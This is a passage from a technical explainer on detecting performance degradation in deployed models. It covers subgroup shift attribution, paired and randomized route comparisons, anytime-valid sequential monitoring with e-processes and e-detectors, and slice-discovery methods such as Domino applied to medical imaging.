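The split also doesn't separate faulty equipment from different patients. A scanner that blurs images causes covariate shift if the inputs in the formula are the images, but the same fault appears in the outcome term if the inputs are only age and diagnosis. The false zeros in the streaming data caused both kinds of change, because more zeros arrived and a zero no longer meant that a customer had stopped listening.

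Which performance measure gets worse can also help identify the cause. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) considers models that diagnose an existing disease. If only the share of patients with the disease changes, the model still ranks sick patients above healthy ones as well as before, but its predicted probabilities become wrong. So if a cancer detector ranks images less well on one scanner, a different share of cancers there can't fully explain the drop, though a larger proportion of subtle cancers could. For models that predict a future event from its causes, a change in patients instead affects the ranking but not the accuracy of the probabilities.

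### How SHIFT looks for affected subgroups and explanations

Dividing the average performance gap between the route and the cases can miss a subgroup on which the system does much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh and colleagues) introduces SHIFT, a method that looks for such subgroups and then for the variables responsible. SHIFT needs labelled cases from both settings.

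1. The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and the tolerance, for example 5% of cases and a two-point fall in accuracy. The researchers advise a minimum of at least 100 cases.
2. The software splits the data in two. It uses the first part to learn how error rates and inputs differ between the settings, and to propose a subgroup that seems to have suffered.
3. It uses the second part to test whether performance in that subgroup has fallen by more than the tolerance. It runs separate tests for covariate and outcome shift. The null hypothesis is that no subgroup of the minimum size has become that much worse.
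4. If a test rejects this hypothesis, the software tries to explain the fall. For each variable or set of variables, it estimates what would have happened if only those variables had shifted, and tests whether this accounts for the fall to within the tolerance.

Testers split the data because a search through many possible subgroups will usually find one that looks bad by chance. Checking that subgroup on cases not used in the search shows whether the problem is real.

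In one simulation, the correct answers changed for a subgroup of 7.8% of cases, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.5%. SHIFT detected the problem 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether data have changed. When the inputs changed instead, SHIFT detected it 94% of the time, and the other two tests detected it 0% and 46% of the time. In two further simulations, one variable caused a large fall in accuracy and another had a negligible effect. SHIFT flagged only the first, whereas every competing method either missed it or also flagged the second.

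The researchers then studied a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They trained it on census data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where accuracy was 13.7% lower on average and 19.4% lower in a subgroup containing about half the people. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Using those variables to update the model for only the affected subgroup raised the model's overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining it for everyone gave an AUC of 0.73 and harmed another subgroup. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

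The other study is closer to the problem of comparing input sources. A model trained at an academic hospital predicted which heart-failure patients would return unexpectedly within 30 days. At a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay, its accuracy was 6.1% lower on average. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the patients there, it was 15.4% lower. SHIFT's leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers suspected that the variable's meaning had changed, and found that the two hospitals' datasets used different methods to extract it. After they corrected this, the fall in accuracy from covariate shift was no longer significant.

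The researchers found the recording problem only by checking how the data had been produced. Without that check, they could easily have attributed the gap to the patients, since the paper's appendix notes that people at safety-net hospitals use emergency departments for very different reasons.

That check was necessary because SHIFT keeps an explanation when the test fails to reject it, and failing to reject is weak evidence when the sample is small. Suppose a subgroup's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the tolerance is five points, and the variable being tested explains none of the rise. With 100 test cases, a simple test at the 5% level would fail to reject the variable as an explanation about 65% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the figure would fall to about 1%.

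If the true explanation is among the candidates and the sample is large enough, SHIFT has at least a 95% chance of keeping it. The researchers acknowledge that it may also keep several wrong ones. If nobody recorded the real cause, such as a scanner's software version, all the explanations it keeps may be wrong, so an engineer should treat them as a list of things to inspect.

### Why even the best possible model can perform unequally

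A gap between subgroups may remain even if the data are representative and no model could do better. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a model that gives the true probability of the outcome for every set of inputs. Suppose each patient at one clinic has either a 5% or a 95% chance of disease, and each patient at another has either a 40% or a 60% chance. If the model always predicts the more likely outcome, it will be wrong 5% of the time at the first clinic and 40% of the time at the second, because disease is harder to predict from the available information for the second clinic's patients.

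To test whether a factor explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one subgroup on that factor, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population and the subgroup. In the example of two working scanners, they would reweight all the cases so that 60% were hard, as with the old scanner. The expected error rate would be 10%, the same as the old scanner's actual rate, so difficulty would explain the old scanner's result.

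The right adjustment depends on how the subgroups differ. Adjusting for the inputs works under covariate shift. Adjusting for the correct answer works when the subgroups differ only in how common the disease is and the model does not use subgroup membership as an input. In other situations, both adjustments may fail to remove the gap. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations and tried the method on Californian census data. Differences in inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public insurance.

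A gap explained by case difficulty may still be avoidable. If a developer trained a tool on very few hard cases, the tool may perform badly on them whichever scanner is used. Adjusting for difficulty will then remove the gap between scanners, even though more training data could have improved the results for patients on both. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish such a poor model from one that is as good as possible.

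Selection bias can make both the simple and adjusted comparisons misleading. In one simulation, the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on its subgroup and its correct answer. The following example applies those chances to two routes, each with 1,000 similar patients, half of whom have a disease.

| | Diseased patients in the data | Healthy patients in the data | Apparent disease rate | True rate |
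|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 250 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 38% | 50% |
| Route B | 125 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 24% | 50% |

A model trained on these data with the route as an input will predict a 38% risk on route A and a 24% risk on route B. If testers collect more data in the same way, both predictions will look correct. But both are too low, and the error is much larger on route B. Testers cannot detect this by analysing the collected cases alone, so they have to find out how cases entered the dataset. One possible cause is biased checking of answers, where staff confirm some results more often than others.

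Pfohl and colleagues wrote mainly about racial and ethnic groups, but their calculations require only a subgroup label for each case, so they also work for scanners or server pools. Interpreting the results takes more care there, because the researchers assume that group membership does not itself cause the inputs or the outcome, whereas a scanner affects the image. If a gap disappears after adjusting for image features, the scanner may still have caused the gap by producing those features.

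The problem is worst when images from two scanners are easy to tell apart. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs almost always reveal the subgroup, adjusting for them appears to explain any gap, whatever its cause. This happens because the two subgroups have hardly any similar cases to compare.

### Sending the same inputs through both routes

An operator can often change the route to see whether the output changes, but can't do the same with a patient's ethnicity. In a paired test, the tester sends the same inputs through both routes, so the case mix is identical.

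Pathologists can send the same cases through different routes by scanning each glass slide more than once. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same slides on three devices and ran three AI models that grade how aggressive a cancer is. They measured agreement between devices with a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On one standard grading scale, the models averaged 0.956, 0.929 and 0.905. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the other results differed by only one grade.

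A paired test can also identify which scanner or kind of case causes problems. *UWarp* (2025) compared a breast-cancer model's predictions across five scanners, at 100 matching points on each of 50 tissue samples. The predictions from one manufacturer's scanner agreed less well with the rest, and large differences tended to occur where cells were densely packed. Comparing such small areas requires aligning the images from different scanners. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 aligned tissue regions, each imaged by five scanners, but they come from only 48 slides, so they are not all independent cases.

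These tests can show without labels that the scanner affects the output, but they don't measure accuracy, since two scanners may lead a model to the same wrong grade. To find out which route is better, the tester needs correct answers, at least for the cases where the outputs differ.

Mammograms are harder to pair, because taking a second one exposes a woman to more radiation. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compared different women and found that three AI systems performed significantly better on Philips images than on GE images. Age, breast density and the proportion of cancers were similar across sites, so the researchers concluded that differences between the women were not the main cause. This is reasonable evidence, but it can't rule out unmeasured differences. The appropriate threshold also depended on the scanner. When the researchers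 set one system's threshold using GE images and applied it to Philips images, the system detected 33% more cancers, but its false positives rose by 442%.

Online services are easier to test because an engineer can send the same prompts to several providers of one model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that providers may use different safety software, context limits or numerical precision under the same model name. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offer the model gpt-oss-120B. Their speed varied twelvefold, and their accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. The table's caption gives a larger gap of 12.5 points and attributes it to versions with lower numerical precision. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems. Unless each service attempted the problems many times,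 chance could produce much of the gap between the best and worst of 19 services.

The tester should run both routes during the same period, because a provider may change its service from one week to the next. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compared providers this way and could tell from a model's outputs which provider was serving it. This shows that the outputs differed between providers, but not that any provider's were worse.

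Prepared tests can also miss the conditions that cause a fault. Anthropic's August 2025 bug depended on how many requests the chips were processing together. An engineer who sent the same prompts through both routes at a quiet hour might have found no difference.

### Assigning cases to routes at random

An operator can avoid this limitation by assigning real cases to routes at random. Each route then receives a similar mix of cases on average, even in aspects of difficulty that nobody recorded.

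Randomly assigning patients to the two scanners would settle the question. If both scanners work properly and the old one merely receives sicker patients, each would then get about 40% hard cases and have an error rate of about 8%. If the old scanner is blurring images, the error rates would remain at about 10% and 6%. The hospital would need roughly 720 labelled cases from each scanner for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

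Software companies already run such experiments. In an A/B test, they assign users at random to one of two versions. In a canary release, they send a small share of traffic to a new version before releasing it to everyone. A canary release is a fair comparison only if the company chooses that traffic at random. If it starts with its own staff or a single country, those users may send easier or harder requests than the rest.

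The company should usually assign whole users or conversations to each route, because a fault in one reply can affect the next. It should also keep the load on each route realistic. If a faulty server pool fails only when busy, sending it 1% of traffic may make it look healthy.

In a hospital, doctors can't ethically assign patients to a scanner at random once they have good reason to believe it gives worse results. If the scanner is still safe to use on test objects, staff can scan the same object on it and on another scanner. Past records may also help if staff used to send patients to whichever scanner was free, but not if the most urgent patients always went to the same one.

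## How can many subgroups be watched continuously without constant false alarms?

The tests described earlier are for one batch analysed once, but most operators want to check more often, so that they don't have to wait for a quarterly review to find a new fault. Statistical methods allow this and need fewer extra labelled cases than one might expect, but they rely on assumptions that real data can violate.

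### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

Suppose an operator tests a healthy route every morning on the previous day's cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% in a month and about 99% in three months.

The operator could instead add each day's cases to the old ones and recalculate the p-value on the growing total. False alarms would then accumulate more slowly, but they wouldn't stop, because the p-value keeps fluctuating and each check is another chance for it to be below 0.05. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and calculated an ordinary p-value after every ten respondents, starting with the 100th. By 2,500 respondents, about 35% of the simulations had produced a false positive. With unlimited data, the figure would typically reach 100%, according to the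 textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against deciding whether to collect more data after checking if the results are significant, which Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The warnings have had little effect. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

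People who monitor AI systems do much the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested what it describes as the industry's standard method for language-model evaluations. After every new case, the method compares a moving window of recent scores with a baseline. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the data streams.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Shewhart's control chart, published in 1931 for monitoring factory production, plots each new measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside set limits. It works well for a sudden large fault but can miss a small persistent one, because it tests each point separately. In 1954 Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

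*KAISEN* (2026) uses a CUSUM to watch the performance gap of clinical models between patients with different kinds of health insurance. For each window of 1,200 patients, the software updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

Here S_t is the latest gap, μ₀ is the normal gap, and κ is an allowance of 0.005 that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later fault. The alarm level is at least 0.15. If the normal gap were 0.020 and the gap jumped to 0.075, the total would grow by 0.05 per window and reach 0.15 in the third. The same formula would work for a gap between two scanners.

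Engineers usually measure how often such a chart raises false alarms by its average run length, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. *KAISEN* reports this together with the detection delay, because a monitor could have a perfect run length by never raising an alarm, or no delay by always raising one.

The average run length can also hide early false alarms. If a chart has a 50% chance of a false alarm at the first case and otherwise raises one at case 1,999, its average run length is 1,000 cases. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) notes that this measure allows false alarms to cluster near the start, and that it allows charts that will eventually raise a false alarm with certainty. Setting the alarm level is also difficult, because many methods need a good simulation or a long record of the healthy system.

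### A measure of evidence that can be checked at any time

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that an operator can check as often as they like. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a betting game. A sceptic starts with £1 and, before each case, bets that the system is worse than it would be under the null hypothesis. The odds give the sceptic no expected gain if the null hypothesis is true. The sceptic reinvests all the money each time and never goes into debt. If the sceptic becomes rich anyway, that is evidence against the null hypothesis.

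Let M_t be the sceptic's money after t cases. M is an e-process if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

E[M_τ] ≤ 1

for every stopping rule τ, meaning any rule that decides when to stop from the data seen so far. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. An operator who raises the alarm when the stake reaches £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking every case for years.

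For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a route's error rate is at most 5%, and the operator bets that it is 10%. After each case, the operator multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result under the bet, divided by its probability at a 5% error rate:

- wrong output: 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2
- correct output: 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1 and the sceptic loses money on average. The table shows the evidence after 100 cases.

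| Errors in 100 cases | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 35 |
| 15 | 331 |

The evidence passes 20 with 12 errors in 100 cases. A one-sided test designed for a single look at the same 100 cases would need only ten errors to give a p-value below 0.05, so being able to look at any time requires two more errors here.

### How long detection takes

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) approximates the average time to an alarm as the logarithm of the alarm level divided by the average growth in log evidence per case. If the true error rate is 10%, that growth is 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207, and the alarm takes roughly ln 20 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 145 cases. The true average is about a dozen cases higher because the evidence usually overshoots 20. Individual runs vary widely around the average.

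To watch 40 subgroups, the operator can use the Bonferroni correction, as for a fixed batch, and raise the alarm level to 40 × 20 = 800. This keeps the chance of any false alarm, in any subgroup and at any time, to 5%. Detecting a subgroup with a 10% error rate then takes ln 800 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 325 cases. The alarm level is 40 times as high, but the wait is only a little over twice as long, because evidence grows by multiplication and going from 20 to 800 takes between five and six doublings. For a severe failure with a 30% error rate, the wait rises from about 18 cases to about 39.

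A bet on the wrong error rate can miss a real failure. If the true rate is 7%, the evidence from a bet on 10% tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound even though the route is outside tolerance. To avoid this, the operator can split the initial £1 equally among bets on 7%, 10% and 30%. The total is still an e-process, and it reaches the alarm threshold of 20 if any one bet multiplies its stake by 60. Detecting a 10% error rate then takes at most about 200 cases instead of 145, and detecting a 7% rate takes about 1,100. The operator must choose the bets before seeing the results they apply to.

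An alarm level of 1/α is also slightly stricter than necessary. In the example with a level of 20, the same overshoot makes the actual chance of a false alarm about 4% rather than 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to an end date can use a lower level and still stop early, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that date.

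Sequential tests needn't be slower than fixed ones. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* considers testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best fixed test needs 280 tosses to keep both error rates to 5%. A sequential test of the kind Wald developed in the 1940s needed about 139 on average when the coin was biased. This test can also stop early and accept that the coin is fair, but someone monitoring a live service has no reason to stop then.

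Hospitals could use e-processes to combine their results. Suppose one hospital's evidence against a scanner model has reached 6, and this prompts another hospital with the same model to start testing. If the second hospital's own cases give evidence of 5, the combined evidence is 6 × 5 = 30, which is enough for an alarm. Ordinary p-values are hard to combine this way, because the second hospital would not have run its test if the first had found little evidence. Both hospitals must count all their results, including any that favour the scanner.

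### When a working system becomes faulty

The example so far applies to a scanner that was faulty from the day it arrived, but many of the recorded failures began later, when a working system was updated. Suppose a route has a 5% error rate for 1,000 cases and then a 10% rate. Over the first 1,000 cases, the sceptic's £1 typically shrinks to about one eighteen-millionth of a pound. The sceptic has to win back all of that loss after the fault begins, so the alarm takes about 950 cases from that point instead of 145.

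Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting a new e-process at every case, as if the fault might have begun there. Their e-detectors either add all these processes together or keep only the largest. The software doesn't need to store them separately, because it can update a single number. If L_n is the multiplier for the latest case (2 or 0.947 in the example) and M₀ = 0, the two versions are:

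- sum (Shiryaev–Roberts): M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)
- largest (CUSUM): M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

Over two correct outputs followed by a wrong one, the sum goes from 0.95 to 1.84 to 5.69, while its largest term stays at 0.95 and then rises to 2.

In the betting story, the sum adds a fresh £1 for every case, so even when the system is healthy, its expected value can grow as large as the number of cases rather than staying at or below 1. An alarm level of b therefore guarantees an average run length of at least b cases, but a false alarm can still happen eventually. Ramdas proves that the chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t/b, which rules out the chart with a 50% chance of a false alarm at the first case. With b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 cases is at most 5%.

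Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter alternative, in which the sceptic divides a single £1 among all possible starting times. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but later starting times get smaller stakes, so later faults take longer to find. The table gives approximate waits in the running example for a fault that doubles the error rate to 10%. The middle row uses a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)) for a fault starting at case j.

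| Method | False alarm guarantee | Cases to detect a fault after 1,000 healthy cases | After 100,000 healthy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process | At most 5% chance, ever | 950 | 81,000 |
| Divided stake | At most 5% chance, ever | 815 | 1,260 |
| E-detector, b = 10,000 | At least 10,000 cases on average | 445 | 445 |

An e-detector is probably the best choice for a service that will run for years, since its operator can tolerate an occasional false alarm but not a monitor that slows down over time. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses similar restarts to monitor deployed credit-risk models.

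These guarantees are measured in labelled cases rather than days. A route with 1,000 labelled cases a day reaches 10,000 in ten days, while a route with ten a week takes 19 years. If both use the same alarm level, the operator may get several false alarms a season from the busy route and almost none from the quiet one, so it makes sense to set the level according to each route's traffic.

### Many detectors and "error over patience"

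Forty e-detectors with an average run length of 10,000 cases each could together produce a false alarm every 250 cases per subgroup. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026; first released in 2025) shows why limiting the false discovery rate instead, as the Benjamini-Hochberg method does for a single batch, fails when monitoring never stops.

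A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, even if no subgroup ever fails. If none has failed, an operator who reports at the first alarm will report only false discoveries, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, whether the alarm came after ten cases or 10,000. Limiting the rate at each fixed time doesn't prevent this, because the time of the report depends on the data. In simulations with no real changes, one method that limits the rate to 5% at any fixed time had made a false report in 91% of runs by step 400.

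Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore measure error relative to how long the operator has been watching. They define error over patience as

EOP = the largest possible value of (error when monitoring stops) ÷ (expected monitoring time)

where the error can be the false discovery rate or the expected number of false reports. The largest value is over every pattern of faults and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. If EOP is at most α, an operator who expects to watch for B steps has an error of at most α × B. To keep the error to 5% over 10,000 steps, the operator sets α = 0.05 ÷ 10,000.

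Two rules decide which of K subgroups to report when each has its own e-detector. The e-d-Bonferroni rule reports every subgroup whose detector reaches K/α, which limits the expected number of false reports. The e-d-BH rule limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the detectors from highest to lowest, finds the last rank r at which the value is at least K/(αr), and reports the top r subgroups. This threshold falls as r grows, so the rule requires less evidence from each subgroup when more of them fail together.

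With 40 subgroups and 10,000 steps, the e-d-Bonferroni alarm level is 40 × 200,000 = 8 million. A subgroup whose error rate rises to 10% reaches that level in only about 770 labelled cases. If a bad update affects ten subgroups at once, e-d-BH can report them all when each reaches 800,000, which takes roughly 660 cases per subgroup.

The researchers tested these rules on 100 simulated streams over 400 steps. In some runs, the average of 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101.

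| Method | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Steps to find 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to find 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, no correction for 100 streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |

With e-d-BH, the correction added 24 steps of delay when ten streams changed and nine when 50 did. The simulated data were well behaved and the software was given the size of the shift in advance, so these delays are probably shorter than an operator would see in practice.

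The subgroups may overlap or depend on one another, so a hospital can watch both a scanner and the ward that uses it. However, each detector has to remain valid when the operator also knows the results from all the other subgroups. The guarantee covers only the list of flagged subgroups at the time the operator stops. A permanent list of every subgroup ever flagged may contain more false alarms than the limit allows.

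### Detectors that raised an alarm in every run

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested such a monitor on real data, and the monitor failed completely. The study used three pretrained forecasting models on five datasets, including weather, electricity and traffic. A small program called a Kalman filter corrected the forecasts as new results arrived, and a monitor related to an e-process tracked the size of the corrections' errors. When the monitor detected a lasting change, it made the filter adapt faster.

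The monitor's alarm level was 20, so if its assumptions had held, at most about seven of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm. Every run raised at least 18. Some runs used a simpler learning method instead of the filter, so the filter wasn't the only cause.

The monitored scores violated the assumption of exchangeability, which means that they would be equally likely in any order. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 correct answers, and a large error at one step tended to be followed by another. The filter's errors also changed as it learned.

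Two control experiments make it unlikely that real changes in weather and traffic explain the result, though they may have caused some of the alarms. When Han and Qu gave the monitor artificial scores that were exchangeable, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. When they ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, it raised an alarm in all 60, so the system's own scores were enough to break the exchangeability assumption. E-detectors did no better, raising alarms in all 135 of the original runs even at a level of 100,000.

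The worked example for one route can fail in a similar way. It assumes that the next output has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever has happened so far. Suppose a healthy speech recognizer is always wrong for 5% of users and always right for the rest, and each user sends five recordings in a row. The overall error rate is still 5%, but one affected user doubles the evidence five times, multiplying it by 32, and the chance of a false alarm rises from about 4% to more than 40%. The operator can restore the guarantee by using one randomly chosen recording from each user. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* uses all of a person's answers but treats each person, rather than each answer, as the independent unit. In simulations where ordinary p-values gave false positive rates of up to 35%, this method's rate stayed below 5%.

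In Han and Qu's study, the automatic response to the alarms caused most of the harm. During a brief period of large errors in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps, so the response never had time to wear off. At the worst step, one model's error was about 12 times as large as with the same filter and no monitor. With the other two models, errors grew out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this failure to one part of the response, a partial reset of the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. The reset alone reproduced the failure in all six runs, while making the filter adapt faster caused it in none of nine. When the filter received correct answers 96 steps late instead of immediately, no run went out of control, although errors were still larger than without the monitor.

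A simpler part of the system, which limited the influence of isolated extreme values on the filter, was worth keeping because it greatly reduced the damage from corrupted labels on several datasets. It had no statistical guarantee, and Han and Qu recommend evaluating such parts separately so that nobody attributes their benefits to the guarantee.

The study also recommends that reports on anytime-valid monitors include the number of alarms raised on clean data. The operator should run the exact software that will be deployed on data known to satisfy the assumptions, for as long as it will run in practice, and check whether successive scores depend on one another. For a hospital, clean data might be several months of labelled scans from a scanner that engineers have confirmed is working. If the monitor repeatedly raises alarms on those scans, raising the alarm level may not help, since even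 a hundredfold increase did not stop the false alarms from the study's e-detectors.

Han and Qu found no existing method that limits the harm from responding to a false alarm. Until one exists, having a person check each alarm is safer than changing the system automatically. If waiting for that check would be dangerous, the automatic response should be one the operator has already tested on a healthy system, such as sending cases to another scanner with enough spare capacity.

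## How can a failing subgroup be found when nobody has named it?

The tests described so far need a list of subgroups, but some failures occur in groups that nobody thought to list, such as Claude Code sessions left idle for more than an hour. Software can search scored cases for such groups. The results are easy to misread, so an operator should treat them as suspected failures and test each one on cases not used in the search.

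### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A well-known example of a hidden subgroup comes from chest X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 images. The model's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.87, close to the published result. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When cases with and without a drain were scored separately, the model did much worse on those without one.

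| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Share of the model's positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, so the model's average score mostly reflected those cases. Those patients were already being treated and were at much less risk. The model was worst at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill.

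A model learns to use whatever helps it predict the label, and a drain is easier to recognize than a collapsed lung. Suppose drains appear in 80% of images with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others. A program that detected only drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and an AUC of (0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.88, but it would miss every untreated collapsed lung. The real model had also learned something about lungs, since an AUC of 0.77 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

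The exact figures are uncertain. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the collection's labels came from radiology reports, without a check of each image, and that some images labelled positive were taken after treatment. But later work supports the explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were consistently more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which a newer system that writes out its reasoning wrongly reported a collapsed lung and gave the drain as its evidence.

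Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers several kinds of case that the data don't distinguish. An expert can list and label these kinds in advance. Doing this showed that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98% caught only 90% of subtle fractures. However, this method can't reveal a kind the expert leaves out. Reviewing mistakes, which exposed the drains, depends on what the reviewer notices and can easily miss rare cases.

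Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used simple software to cluster images by the model's internal representation of them. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. An analyst comparing the clusters would probably have spotted the difference. On bone X-rays, however, the same software barely separated the images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

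### How Domino searches for subgroups

Researchers call this kind of automated search slice discovery. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method of the same name, which has three steps.

1. **Represent each case as numbers.** A neural network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images have similar lists. CLIP does the same for text, which puts a snowy photograph close to the word "snow".
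2. **Group the cases.** The software looks for groups whose members have similar embeddings and also similar labels and predictions. A group might consist of snowy street scenes in which the model missed a stop sign.
3. **Describe each group.** The software averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common label. For the missed stop signs, this removes most of what stop signs have in common and leaves the snow. The software then picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

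In the second step, the software scores how well a case fits group j as

P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ

The analyst chooses γ, which sets how much errors count in the grouping. At zero, the software ignores errors and groups cases only by similarity. At a high value, it groups them mostly by type of error, so the cases in a group may have little else in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known failures, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the failing subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed nearly two-thirds of them, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. In about 35% of settings, the phrase Domino ranked first was the subgroup's exact name. When a model relied on an irrelevant feature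 in photographs, comparable to the chest drains, simply sorting cases by label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping.

### What newer methods changed

Domino needs labels to form its groups, and labels are scarce after deployment. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, formed groups without labels, although they still needed labels to measure each group's accuracy. They first added two artificial marks, each correlated with disease, to chest X-rays, and treated one as recorded and the other as hidden. The software had no information about either mark, but its groups revealed the large accuracy gap that the hidden one caused.

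The next test used real data without added marks. The software learned 15 groups from one set of images and applied them to another. Among 22,281 chest X-rays, it consistently found groups on which the model was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% for most groups. No group defined by recorded properties such as age, sex or other illnesses had accuracy that low. The discovered groups didn't match age, sex or ethnicity well, so the study shows that the model failed on certain images but not what those images had in common.

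In a collection of skin lesions, the software found a group of 738 on which the model was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors must have been false positives. The software groups cases partly by the model's predictions, and this group may consist largely of lesions the model called malignant. When cancer is rare, most positive results are wrong even if the model is good, so the low accuracy is less alarming than it sounds. Groups based on age or sex don't depend on the model's predictions, which makes Bissoto and colleagues' comparison between them and the software's groups somewhat uneven.

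A different approach searches directly for cases that are both similar and badly handled. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each case to those with the most similar embeddings. Their software then gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 to maximize

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ measures how wrong the model was on case i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is one of case i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours cases with large errors, and the second favours cases with many links to one another, a property called manifold compactness. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums. The analyst also limits the group's size. The table shows results from 886 settings with known failures. Each result is the share of a discovered group's ten top-ranked cases that belonged to the failing subgroup.

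| Why the model failed | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| It relied on an irrelevant feature | 36% | 47% |
| The subgroup was rare in training | 53% | 61% |
| Many training labels were wrong | 52% | 61% |

Yu and colleagues also applied the method to a model that detects objects in driving scenes. The model scored 71.4 overall on a standard measure of pedestrian detection, but 53.8 in the group the method found. The sampled images from that group all showed night-time scenes, a setting an operator could easily test separately.

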